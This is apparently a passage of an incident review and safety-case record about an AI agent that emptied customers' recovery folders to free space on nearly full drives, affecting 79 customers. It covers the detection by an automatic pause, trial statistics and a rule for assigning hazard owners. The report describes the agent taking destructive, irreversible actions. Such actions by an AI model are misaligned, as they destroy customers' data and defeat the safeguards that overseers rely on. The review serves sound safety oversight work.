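| 1 October | Rahman proposes closing the hazard, and Tanner refuses | Rahman |
| 9 October | New trials satisfy Tanner, and Rahman closes the hazard | Closed, but still in the log |
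| 12 October | Falk accepts the risk of returning to full release | Rahman still owns the agent's other risks |

The agent had been emptying customers' recovery folders to make room when their drives were nearly full. This was a new hazard, because the safety case relied on those folders to make wrongful deletions reversible. None of the trials had used a nearly full drive. From 1 June to 18 August, the agent emptied the folders of 79 customers while carrying out about 7.9 million tasks, a rate of about once in 100,000 tasks, or once a day. Of those customers, 52 could restore their files from their own backups.

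The automatic pause worked even though the hazard had no owner. Without the pause, the report would have sat in Marsh's old mailbox. If customers reported such cases about every 50 days, the agent might have emptied another 50 folders before anyone heard of the problem again.

Rahman based her proposal of 1 October on 30 days without an incident, or 150,000 tasks at 5,000 a day. Even without a fix, the agent would have emptied only about 1.5 folders on average in that time, with a 22 per cent chance of emptying none (*e*⁻¹·⁵). Tanner asked instead for trials on nearly full drives. The old version emptied the folder in 12 of 200 runs and the new version in none of 500, a difference that chance could not plausibly explain.

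The company now requires somebody to talk with a departing employee and sign for each hazard under that employee's name before a manager can complete the departure. Had this rule been in place in July, the customer's message would have reached a person on the morning of 18 August. It would not have saved the folders the agent had already emptied, because neither Marsh nor her successor would have known to look for them.
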